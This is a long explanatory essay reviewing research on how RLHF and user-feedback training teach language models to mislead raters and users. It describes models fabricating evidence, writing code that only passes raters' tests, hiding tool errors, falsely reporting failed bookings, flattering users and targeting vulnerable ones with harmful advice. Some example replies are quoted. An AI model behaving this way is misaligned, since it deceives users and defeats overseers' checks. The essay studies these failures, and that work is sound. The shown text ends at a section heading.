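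Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. Correctness is agreement with the ground truth. Human approval is whether a rater with limited time accepts the output. The training reward is a score from an automatic substitute for the raters, used because people cannot judge every output during training. The model never gets a score from the raters who later test it, so it can mislead them only if something it learns from the automatic scores also persuades people.

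In the reading task, a model answers a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argues for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

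In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model writes solutions to algorithmic problems. A program counts as correct if it passes all the unit tests for its problem (34 on average), each of which runs the program on a set input and checks the result. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how they had seen raters work. Raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters. Actual correctness had a correlation of 0.49 with raters' verdicts.

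The researchers then had people judge outputs for 250 questions in each task. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether a model had been trained with RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgments.

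| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares equally wrong outputs.

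If we assume correctness stayed exactly constant, the first two rows also show how the extra approval was split between right and wrong outputs. Let w be the rise in the share of outputs that were wrong and accepted, and c the rise in the share that were right and accepted. Approval then rises by w + c. The error rate rises by w − c, because accepting more right outputs means wrongly rejecting fewer. For programming, w ≈ 14.4 and c ≈ 0, so nearly all the new approval went to wrong programs. For reading with the general reward model, w is 8.4 and c is 1.0. With the task-specific reward model, w is 10.8 and c is −4.8, so raters accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Their final error rate was 58.5%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

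Carelessness among the raters doesn't explain this. In the three set-ups, between 71% and 90% of individual raters made more errors after the model was trained. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### How the wrong outputs got through

The reading model invented evidence even before RLHF, but much of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and raters noticed. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the model argued for the wrong answer with statistics on the economic benefits of open access. Wen and colleagues class these statistics as fabricated, but the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing.

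The trained model also selected quotations that suited its answer. In one story, the Belphins who govern the Earth are robots. The model argued that they were an alien race, citing the story's references to travel beyond the stars, and the rater concluded that the model had provided the evidence needed. Having the passage available did not help the rater, because that sort of evidence seems correct when checked against the text.

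Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, so raters could tell that something was wrong. After training, it argued consistently for one side, which would be a virtue in a correct answer. But most of its errors remained, and training had removed the signs by which raters recognised them.

The results for programs were similar. The untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five, even though the raters' tests weren't used in training. In one case, the rater caught the untrained model's wrong program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on testing it, and training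 had taught the model to pass tests like these.

Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to look for signs that the model represented its programs internally as wrong. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it when given a trigger. On the RLHF model, Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing. The model may have had no such representation, or it may have had one that this probe could not find. The programs could be deceptive in either case under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

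### A reward for being right

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues replaced the stand-ins with the ground truth. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. On a sample of 160 questions, correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong outputs grew much less than with the original rewards.

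The reading model's reward no longer depended on its argument, so its arguments stayed unconvincing and raters often answered they were unsure. In the programming task, raters became more confident and their confidence was better justified.

A model can therefore win more approval without being right more often, and it can also become more accurate with little gain in approval. A developer who judged these models by approval alone could have preferred the ones that had learned less.

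### The critics and the reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found two problems with the reading task that the original paper does not mention. The reward models scored each argument without access to the passage. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens of the passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate left out information it needed in 86% to 88% of cases. When a model usually can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognise it, almost the only way for the model to get a higher reward is to make its arguments sound better.

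They had become suspicious because their own reproduction of the training produced a model that chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The published pre-RLHF model already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They switched to the newer Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the speaker and the reward model, and had the speaker reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed at around 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model did little better than chance. But its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose, so the choice of model or prompt must also have contributed to the original pattern.

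This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary RLHF would leave the reading model no more accurate. It is weaker evidence about whether raters would have been misled, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. A more accurate model may still be more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose raters accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before the corrected training and 70.2% after it, as in the original experiment. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were wrong and accepted would fall from about 24% to 20%. Users would be somewhat better off overall, but the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

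Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because real raters cannot check a long article in a few minutes. They added that judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either, that training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they had never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier judges had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

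The reply is partly right about the reward model, since many raters do judge answers without opening the source. But raters' limits don't justify shortening the passage for the speaker. The reading result is therefore best treated as a case in which both the speaker and the reward model lacked most of the facts. Even so, if the control experiment used the same shortened passages, its rise in correctness means that the speaker could have found some of the right answers, and that the original reward gave it too little incentive to do so.

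The programming result is more reliable. Chandna and colleagues found that the training also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun this task, but they doubted that these faults explained most of the effect. The larger limitation is that the reward was based on only the two easiest tests, so it missed most bugs by design, and a developer who had all 34 tests would use them. The experiment is informative about tasks that lack a complete set of tests and about raters who check programs quickly. It used ten raters and a model that is now old and small, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems.

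### Paying for a claim that nobody can check

A few tests can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when a reward with this weakness teaches a model to bluff. Their rewards come from software, not human raters, but a rater who approves whatever they cannot fault rewards a model in the same way.

In one of their tasks, a small model has to judge whether a program contains a bug. It can answer "correct", which earns b without any check. Or it can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which earns r if the input really does expose the bug. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model's inputs work a fraction p of the time, the honest answer earns pr on average, so honesty should survive when

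pr / b > 1.

One of their coding models found working inputs 73.5% of the time before RL. If both answers receive the same reward, the ratio is 0.735 and bluffing gets more reward on average, even though the model can usually prove that the bug is there. For honesty to do as well as bluffing, the reward for the honest answer must be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, including code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. Some runs just below 1 also stayed honest, because the model got better at proving its case before bluffs replaced its attempts to do so. When they rewarded the honest answer at random, with the same average reward at the start, improvement brought no extra reward, and every run below the threshold ended in bluffing.

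Increasing the reward for finding faults does not solve the problem. At a ratio of 3, the two coding models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, because the high reward for answering "buggy" led them to give that answer for programs without bugs too. A rater who scores criticism too highly could presumably have the same effect.

On one set of logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov also fitted a probe before RL, and it could still extract the right answer from the model after the model had learned to bluff. In that case, training had changed what the model reported but not its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues did not find this with their probe, but they were testing free-form programs with a probe built for another model's behaviour.

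### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also miss errors because they never see the evidence. An AI agent can run hundreds of commands and then present a short report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF in this situation. In its model, the rater sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the outcome they think likely. RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

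In the main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second program that depends on it. The rater reads a log. The rater values success at 11, a failure with an error message in the log at −4, and stopping after the driver at 1. The assistant can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is how much the rater would mind the concealment.

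When r = 5, a hidden failure is worth −9. Suppose also that the installation succeeds half the time. If a log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have failed and hidden the error. A rater who gives the second explanation a probability of 0.2 expects the log to be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1.

| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average value to the rater |
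|---|---|---|
| Tries, and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Hiding errors looks best to the rater, although logging them is worth 2.5 more. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant earns a higher score by making the rater overestimate its performance. In general, hiding a failed attempt looks better than logging it if the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is one half here. A rater with a suspicion of 0.6 would value the ambiguous log at −5, so the assistant would do better by logging its errors.

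A rater's suspicion can also lead the assistant to make worse choices. If the installation succeeds only one time in ten, trying it with full logging is worth −2.5 on average, so the assistant should stop after the driver. But to the suspicious rater, stopping looks like a hidden failure and appears to be worth −5. The assistant therefore tries the installation anyway, because the rater will at least see the attempt as honest. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the assistant gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. Another example is writing a long log that the rater doesn't want, just to prove that an installation worked.

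Their proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Under that assumption, if the best-looking behaviour is not among the truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best, the behaviour RLHF selects must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof assumes that the rater does not know how the assistant behaves. A perfectly rational rater who did know would be right on average, and the gap would close. For example, if the assistant always tries the second installation and hides its failures, a log that mentions only the driver always means failure, and this rater would value it at −9. Real raters might learn this after discovering a few hidden failures. A reward model trained on their earlier verdicts would still value the log at −1, just as the judge who had stopped learning kept trusting the prosecutor's flag.

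A developer could try to correct for what raters don't see. In four toy cases with a simulated rater, Lang and colleagues gave the training procedure an exact description of the rater's beliefs. It then found the best action in three cases, while ordinary RLHF had found it in none, although they attributed one of the three successes to luck. Nobody has such an exact description of real raters' beliefs, and even a perfect one may not be enough. If the log looks the same after every successful installation, the developer cannot tell from the rater's verdicts whether the rater would mind the assistant suppressing error messages.

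### A mild preference becomes a strong habit

Even a rater who sees everything may like some answers for reasons other than accuracy. Shapira and colleagues trace how raters' preference for agreement passes into the reward model and then into the language model's behaviour.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters comparing a reply that agrees with one that corrects the user choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model would then score the agreeing reply higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose also that the model agreed with such users 30% of the time before training, and that all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies another. Training with a KL penalty weight of 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, which raises agreement to 39%. A weight of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, which raises agreement to 96%. The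 model would then correct users only 4% of the time, although raters preferred the correction 40% of the time.

In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep this kind of sycophancy from rising above its starting rate. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would leave the model agreeing 30% of the time. This would prevent RLHF from making the model more sycophantic, but would not reduce the sycophancy it already had.

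### What happened to truthfulness

Comparisons of models before and after RLHF have had mixed results. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on a public set of human preferences. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions, fell by an average of 25%.

Most of the fall came in the earlier step, in which the models imitated the responses that people had preferred, so the reward was probably not the main cause. The preference data also made the models better at recognising immoral actions, which they failed to do 57% of the time before training and about 40% afterwards. In the mushroom game, by contrast, the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral were more truthful than the base versions. RLHF combines data, imitation and reward, so comparing the finished models with the originals does not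 show what effect each part had.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for whether it is true. In the main test, a simulated shop, an assistant has information about three products, while the customer wants a particular feature but can see only the prices. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information either way. They compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction.

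| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant's "yes" had lost most of its value to the customer. If the three situations are equally common, then when the assistant claimed that the product has the feature, its information supported the claim 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. For an assistant that always said "yes", the figure would be 33%.

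Liang and colleagues also asked whether the model had become confused or had stopped reporting what it believed. They estimated its belief in a claim from the probability it gave to the answer in a multiple-choice question, and compared that with the claims it made to customers. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|,

so it is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. They conclude that the model had become less committed to telling the truth, rather than less able to recognise it. This is plausible, but a model that says "yes" to almost everything will tend to have a low correlation whatever it believes, so the index partly repeats what the table already showed.

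The shop also makes such an effect easier to find, because the customer cannot check anything and likes good news, and because the trained models and the shop come from the same earlier research. Liang and colleagues found much smaller changes on a wider set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants gave advice or recommended products and services. Empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead) each rose by 8 to 10 percentage points. On political questions, the rises were 4 to 10 points.

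Those figures depend on another language model's judgement of what counts as empty or misleading. That model agreed with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the human judges agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. The table of product claims is firmer evidence, since it compares the assistant's claims with the information the researchers gave it.

In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8 points and unverified claims by 55.6. Liang and colleagues then estimated the loss to the customer associated with each. The loss associated with paltering nearly doubled after training, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss associated with unverified claims changed little, from 0.58 to 0.53. This suggests that asking raters to check each statement for accuracy would leave much of the harm in place, since a paltering answer can pass every such check. The estimate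 does not prove that paltering caused the losses, however, because the assistant may have paltered most about the products that suited the customer least.

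## Training on the reactions of users

The paid raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments judged answers to questions unrelated to their own lives. A chatbot's users rate replies to their own questions, often on private matters, so a reply can influence the person who then scores it. A user who gives a thumbs-up to bad advice may also go on to follow it, whereas a rater who accepts a wrong answer has made a mistake at work.

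Developers still have good reasons to want feedback from users. It is free and plentiful, and it comes from the people the product is meant to serve. Training on it could also produce a model that adapts to each user, but this creates a risk that paid rating mostly lacks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. With a user, it may have the conversation so far and notes from earlier ones, so it can learn what works on that kind of person.

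Like paid raters, users like agreement and can't see what the model did behind the scenes. They also tend to react before they know how the advice turned out, and a few may reward harmful replies on purpose. Williams and colleagues built simulated users with weaknesses like these and trained language models to get positive feedback from them.

### Four settings with simulated users

Each conversation began with one of about 128,000 situations written by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Conversations lasted one or two turns.

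The researchers trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad and so doesn't need pairs of replies to compare. In each round, they marked the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad. They trained the model on these, let the new version talk to more users, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. A company would be doing much the same if it kept collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, retraining its chatbot on them and releasing the new version.

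The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been through safety training and behaved well at the start in nearly every case. It then learned a different bad habit in each of four settings:

- In therapy-style talk, users describe a harmful habit and reward replies that endorse it. A restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife asks for help with his anger. A trained model blames the staff and tells him to shout more.
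- In booking help, the booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error message. A couple wants a restaurant table for their anniversary, and the trained model reports that it has booked one.
- In advice on actions, users are unsure whether to do something risky. Those who do it have a good experience in the simulation, which can raise their later ratings. A transplant patient bothered by side effects asks about skipping one dose of medicine, and the trained model says that one dose won't make a huge difference.
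- In political questions, users reveal their views through the way they ask. One asks whether change sometimes requires violence, and the trained model answers that real change comes only through force.

The average ratings rose in all four settings:

| Setting | Rating before training | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking help | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on actions | 8.4 | 9.5 |
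| Political questions | 6.8 | 9.6 |

These figures measure how pleased the simulated users were. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judged most of the harm. Harm also rose in every setting, often within a few rounds of training. In later runs on therapy-style talk, the share of replies to susceptible users that were harmful reached 100% on the most dangerous topics. Three sizes of another model, Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

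Some behaviours spread beyond the setting where they were rewarded. The model trained to give advice on actions had never been trained on bookings, but it also began to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and booking users rated it 7.7. But the model trained on bookings pleased therapy users slightly less than the original model had.

### Learning whom to indulge

In the first experiments by Williams and colleagues, every user was "gameable", meaning a harmful reply could win their approval. That is plausible for bookings, where no user can see the error, but much less so for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Most rewarded sound advice, and as few as 2% rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits.

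The model learned to give harmful replies to the 2% and behaved well with everyone else. It told the two groups apart using notes from earlier conversations, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. This model advised the restaurant owner to shout more. When the researchers changed only his character traits, so that he was open to feedback about his anger, it praised his courage in facing the problem and offered to help him find its causes.

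The ratings show why targeting pays. Among therapy users, the model trained only on gameable ones raised their ratings by 4.3 points over the original model, but lowered the other users' ratings by 5.4 points, from 6.8 to 1.4. If those are the only two ways to reply, indulging a user pays on average only when the chance that the user is gameable exceeds

5.4 / (4.3 + 5.4), or about 55%.

If 2% of users are gameable and the model cannot distinguish them from the rest, it should therefore give everyone sound advice. A clue would have to be about 60 times as common among gameable users as among the rest to raise the probability that a user is gameable from 2% to 55%. The notes in the experiment provided such a clue, but a real user's history might not.

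Williams and colleagues also tested weaker and stranger clues. When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the first group even faster than when the notes called them gullible. They also removed the notes, leaving only subtle differences in the users' messages, or no differences until the user had replied once. The model then gave harmful replies to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. But half the users in all these tests were gameable, so a clue needed to be only about 1.2 times as common among them for indulgence to increase the model's reward. The tests show that a model can pick up on faint signs when the vulnerable group is large, which is much easier than when only one user in fifty is vulnerable.

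When a model targets a small group of users, the harm can barely show in an average. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 90% of a group that makes up 2% of users, and to nobody else. If everyone talks to it equally often, only 1.8% of conversations are harmful. Someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 16% chance of finding no harmful ones, and will most likely find one or two, which are easy to dismiss as accidents.

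The average can even improve. If the original model gave harmful replies to 3% of users in both groups, and training cut this to 1% for the majority while raising it to 90% for the minority, the overall rate would be

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 90% = 2.78%.

A developer comparing this with the original 3% would conclude that the model had become slightly safer.

Standard tests can also miss the behaviour, because their prompts may contain none of the signs that trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran the therapy models on public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. The sycophancy score measures how much a user's hints about the right answer change the model's accuracy. The toxicity score is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic.

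| Model | Sycophancy score | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 12% |
| All users gameable | 0.21 | 18% |
| 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 10% |
| Safety data added to training | 0.06 | 4% |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original on these tests. The booking model scored the same as before training, although it had learned to lie about bookings. Neither test requires a model to report on a failed task.

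The models' written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it sometimes also wrote that it was willing to manipulate. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and it appeared even though the training had never used written reasoning. It makes deception as hard to distinguish from error here as it was for the simulated prosecutors. A monitor that checks only for stated bad intentions would miss many of these replies.

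### Safety data and a second model's veto

To test one obvious remedy, the researchers mixed public safety data into every round of training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations, but it improved the scores in the last row of the table, so a developer who relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the remedy worked.

Vetoes, in which GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations before the model could learn from them, worked better. The researchers tried basing the vetoes on a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining versions didn't always combine their advantages. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll says that vetoes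 reduced harm somewhat in therapy-style conversations but only slightly in booking help.

Training went wrong for different reasons in the two settings. In therapy-style conversations, the judge recognised and removed most harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them, apparently by extrapolating from the borderline replies that had passed. One trained model told a lorry driver who smoked to stay awake that smoking was a necessary tool for the job. A developer could also use the judge to block most of these replies before they reached the user.

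In booking help, the judge itself failed, even though it could see the error messages and its instructions said that hiding an error from the user was deception. With the veto in place, the model stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings and began talking users out of booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about reading so many subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring, suggested trying a shorter film first, and didn't mention the error.

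Subtitles can be tiring, so a fact-checker would have nothing to correct. The reply is still deceptive on Tarsney's account, because it leaves out the fact the user most needs. It may well be manipulative too, if the user would otherwise have wanted to try again later. The veto removed a lie that the user would have discovered at the cinema, but left a behaviour that the user might never notice. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the manipulation reappears in another form as long as the feedback still rewards it. The penalty on the simulated prosecutors had a similar weakness with misleading omissions.

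### How much the researchers built in

Williams and colleagues told the gameable therapy users to reward encouragement of harmful habits. They also made every booking fail and made risky actions turn out well, at least in the short term. It is hardly surprising that the best-rated behaviour was harmful, and they acknowledge that targeting is to be expected when only targeting can earn the highest reward.

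The label "gullible" also doesn't quite fit the simulated users. Their notes describe people who are easy to persuade, but they consistently give higher ratings to responses that permit them to do what they already want. They resemble people looking for an excuse more than people fooled by a clever argument. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models will learn to flatter such users than that models will learn to change anyone's mind.

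The setup did not guarantee that training would find these strategies easily. KTO has no special method for exploring new behaviour, and the starting model's safety training worked against the best-rated replies. The model could have learned only a warmer tone, but it quickly learned the harmful replies and learned to reserve them for the users who rewarded them. The transfer from advice to bookings was not built into the ratings either.

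The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, which might give a model more room to manipulate, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase much beyond the level in conversations of one or two turns. They blame their training method, which is reasonable, but the effect of longer conversations remains untested. The study also had no real users, partly because encouraging real people's harmful habits would be unethical. The researchers cite Wen and colleagues' finding that training a model on approval can lead it to mislead paid raters. That finding shows real people can reward bad answers, but it doesn't show how many users would reward encouragement of a harmful habit.

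### What real users reward

Meta has tested training on real users' reactions in its chatbot, Meta AI. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used Love reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand receives one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then used it, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested versions that gave Love reactions no, moderate or heavy weight, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

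| | No weight | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heavy weight raised Love reactions by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies, but the version trained with it lost 16% on helpfulness. Both trained versions lost some safety. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

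The model said "bye" more often after training because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. It learned to say goodbye early, and in some conversations kept repeating it turn after turn when the user typed gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Neither this flaw in the reward nor the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed is manipulation. They didn't measure whether the model agreed with users' mistakes or gave worse advice to vulnerable people, but two of their findings suggest where to look for such behaviour. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react to a refusal with Love, and filtering its training data barely helped. The biggest increases in Love reactions came in role-play, relationship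 support and companionship, where users are more likely to be lonely or distressed.

Better evidence about such conversations comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations without seeing the raw text. They looked for replies that could give a user a distorted picture of reality, replace the user's own moral judgement, or take over a personal decision. They call this disempowerment potential because they could rarely see what the user did next. The most common severe kind was distortion of reality, which was possible in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

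That is a much smaller group than the 2% in the simulations, and vulnerable users are not necessarily gameable. But if a model gave harmful replies in 90% of these conversations, only 0.3% of all conversations would be harmful.

Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received thumbs-up more often than average. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, light training on these raw ratings would tend to make such replies more common. The comparison can't show that the problematic replies caused the higher approval, though, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

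Ratings were much lower when users had recognised the harm. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the model, but well below average when they had acted on its words, for instance by sending a message it had written for them. Many of those who had acted expressed regret. User ratings are therefore least useful for detecting harm when the user still believes what the model said.

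Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would have the same bias. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, and selected the replies that a standard reward model scored highest. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selection didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much, so the reward model neither favoured them, as users appeared to, nor filtered them out.

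### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it was too eager to please. The company had finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

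OpenAI's update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer and more careful account, published on 2 May, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

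OpenAI knew that it had added the thumbs reward and that the updated model was more sycophantic, but it only suspected that the reward had helped cause the increase. Neither account reports the natural test, which would have been to train a version with all the other changes but without the thumbs data.

The suspected mechanism is plausible, and it would explain why each change looked beneficial by itself. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.12 higher. The candid reply still leads by 0.08 if either signal is added alone, but the flattering reply leads by 0.04 if both are added.

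How the tests failed is better documented. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Such trials relied partly on thumbs ratings, which training had already rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

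Unlike the targeting in Williams and colleagues' experiment, the change in GPT-4o was noticeable enough for OpenAI to decide within days that the model was misbehaving. If the same training had affected only a small group of vulnerable users, OpenAI would probably have seen no problem during the trial or the first weekend.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying one, even when its metrics are good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. It did not promise to stop training on users' reactions. In its first statement, the company said it would revise how it collected feedback and give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That might discourage empty flattery, but a user who has come to depend on a chatbot may be satisfied with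 it for a long time.

### Disclosure and testing since then

In 2025, OpenAI and Meta made what are still the clearest statements by large developers that they train on users' reactions. Smaller companies were open about it earlier. Williams and colleagues cite Chai, a chatbot platform, and Replika, a companion chatbot. They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the only platforms known to optimise user feedback. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable users, however they are trained.

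It is less clear whether Anthropic trains on user feedback. Sharma and colleagues warn of bad incentives "if such feedback is used to train preference models", without saying that it is. They do say human feedback remains central to training chatbots in general, although developers now often add artificial examples based on written principles.

Developers have also begun to report sycophancy in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. In the 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, though Sonnet 5's overall alignment still trailed that of the company's more capable recent models. Anthropic adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A model can avoid flattery by being needlessly discouraging, so a lower sycophancy score doesn't by itself mean better advice.

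Results for user wellbeing are less encouraging. In the 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports mixed results for Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 on safety tests that cover wellbeing and several other topics. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. These results concern safety in general, so they don't show whether the model manipulates users.

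An overall sycophancy score or a broad safety result cannot rule out targeting. A more direct test would follow Williams and colleagues' comparison with the restaurant owner. The tester would send the same request with different user histories and report the results for the worst-treated group as well as the average. Developers who train on real reactions would have to draw those histories from the kinds of users who supplied the feedback, because a model may have learned to respond to signs that nobody thought to include, such as a fondness for red.

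## Rewards that count only when the listener is right

Many users who approve of bad advice do so before they know how it will turn out. A developer can still base the reward on the listener, but reward the speaker only when the listener ends up with a true belief or a good outcome. The speaker then gains nothing by being convincing when it is wrong. Experiments with such rewards have mostly gone well, but each relied on a person or some other means of checking the speaker.

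### Sounding sure only when right

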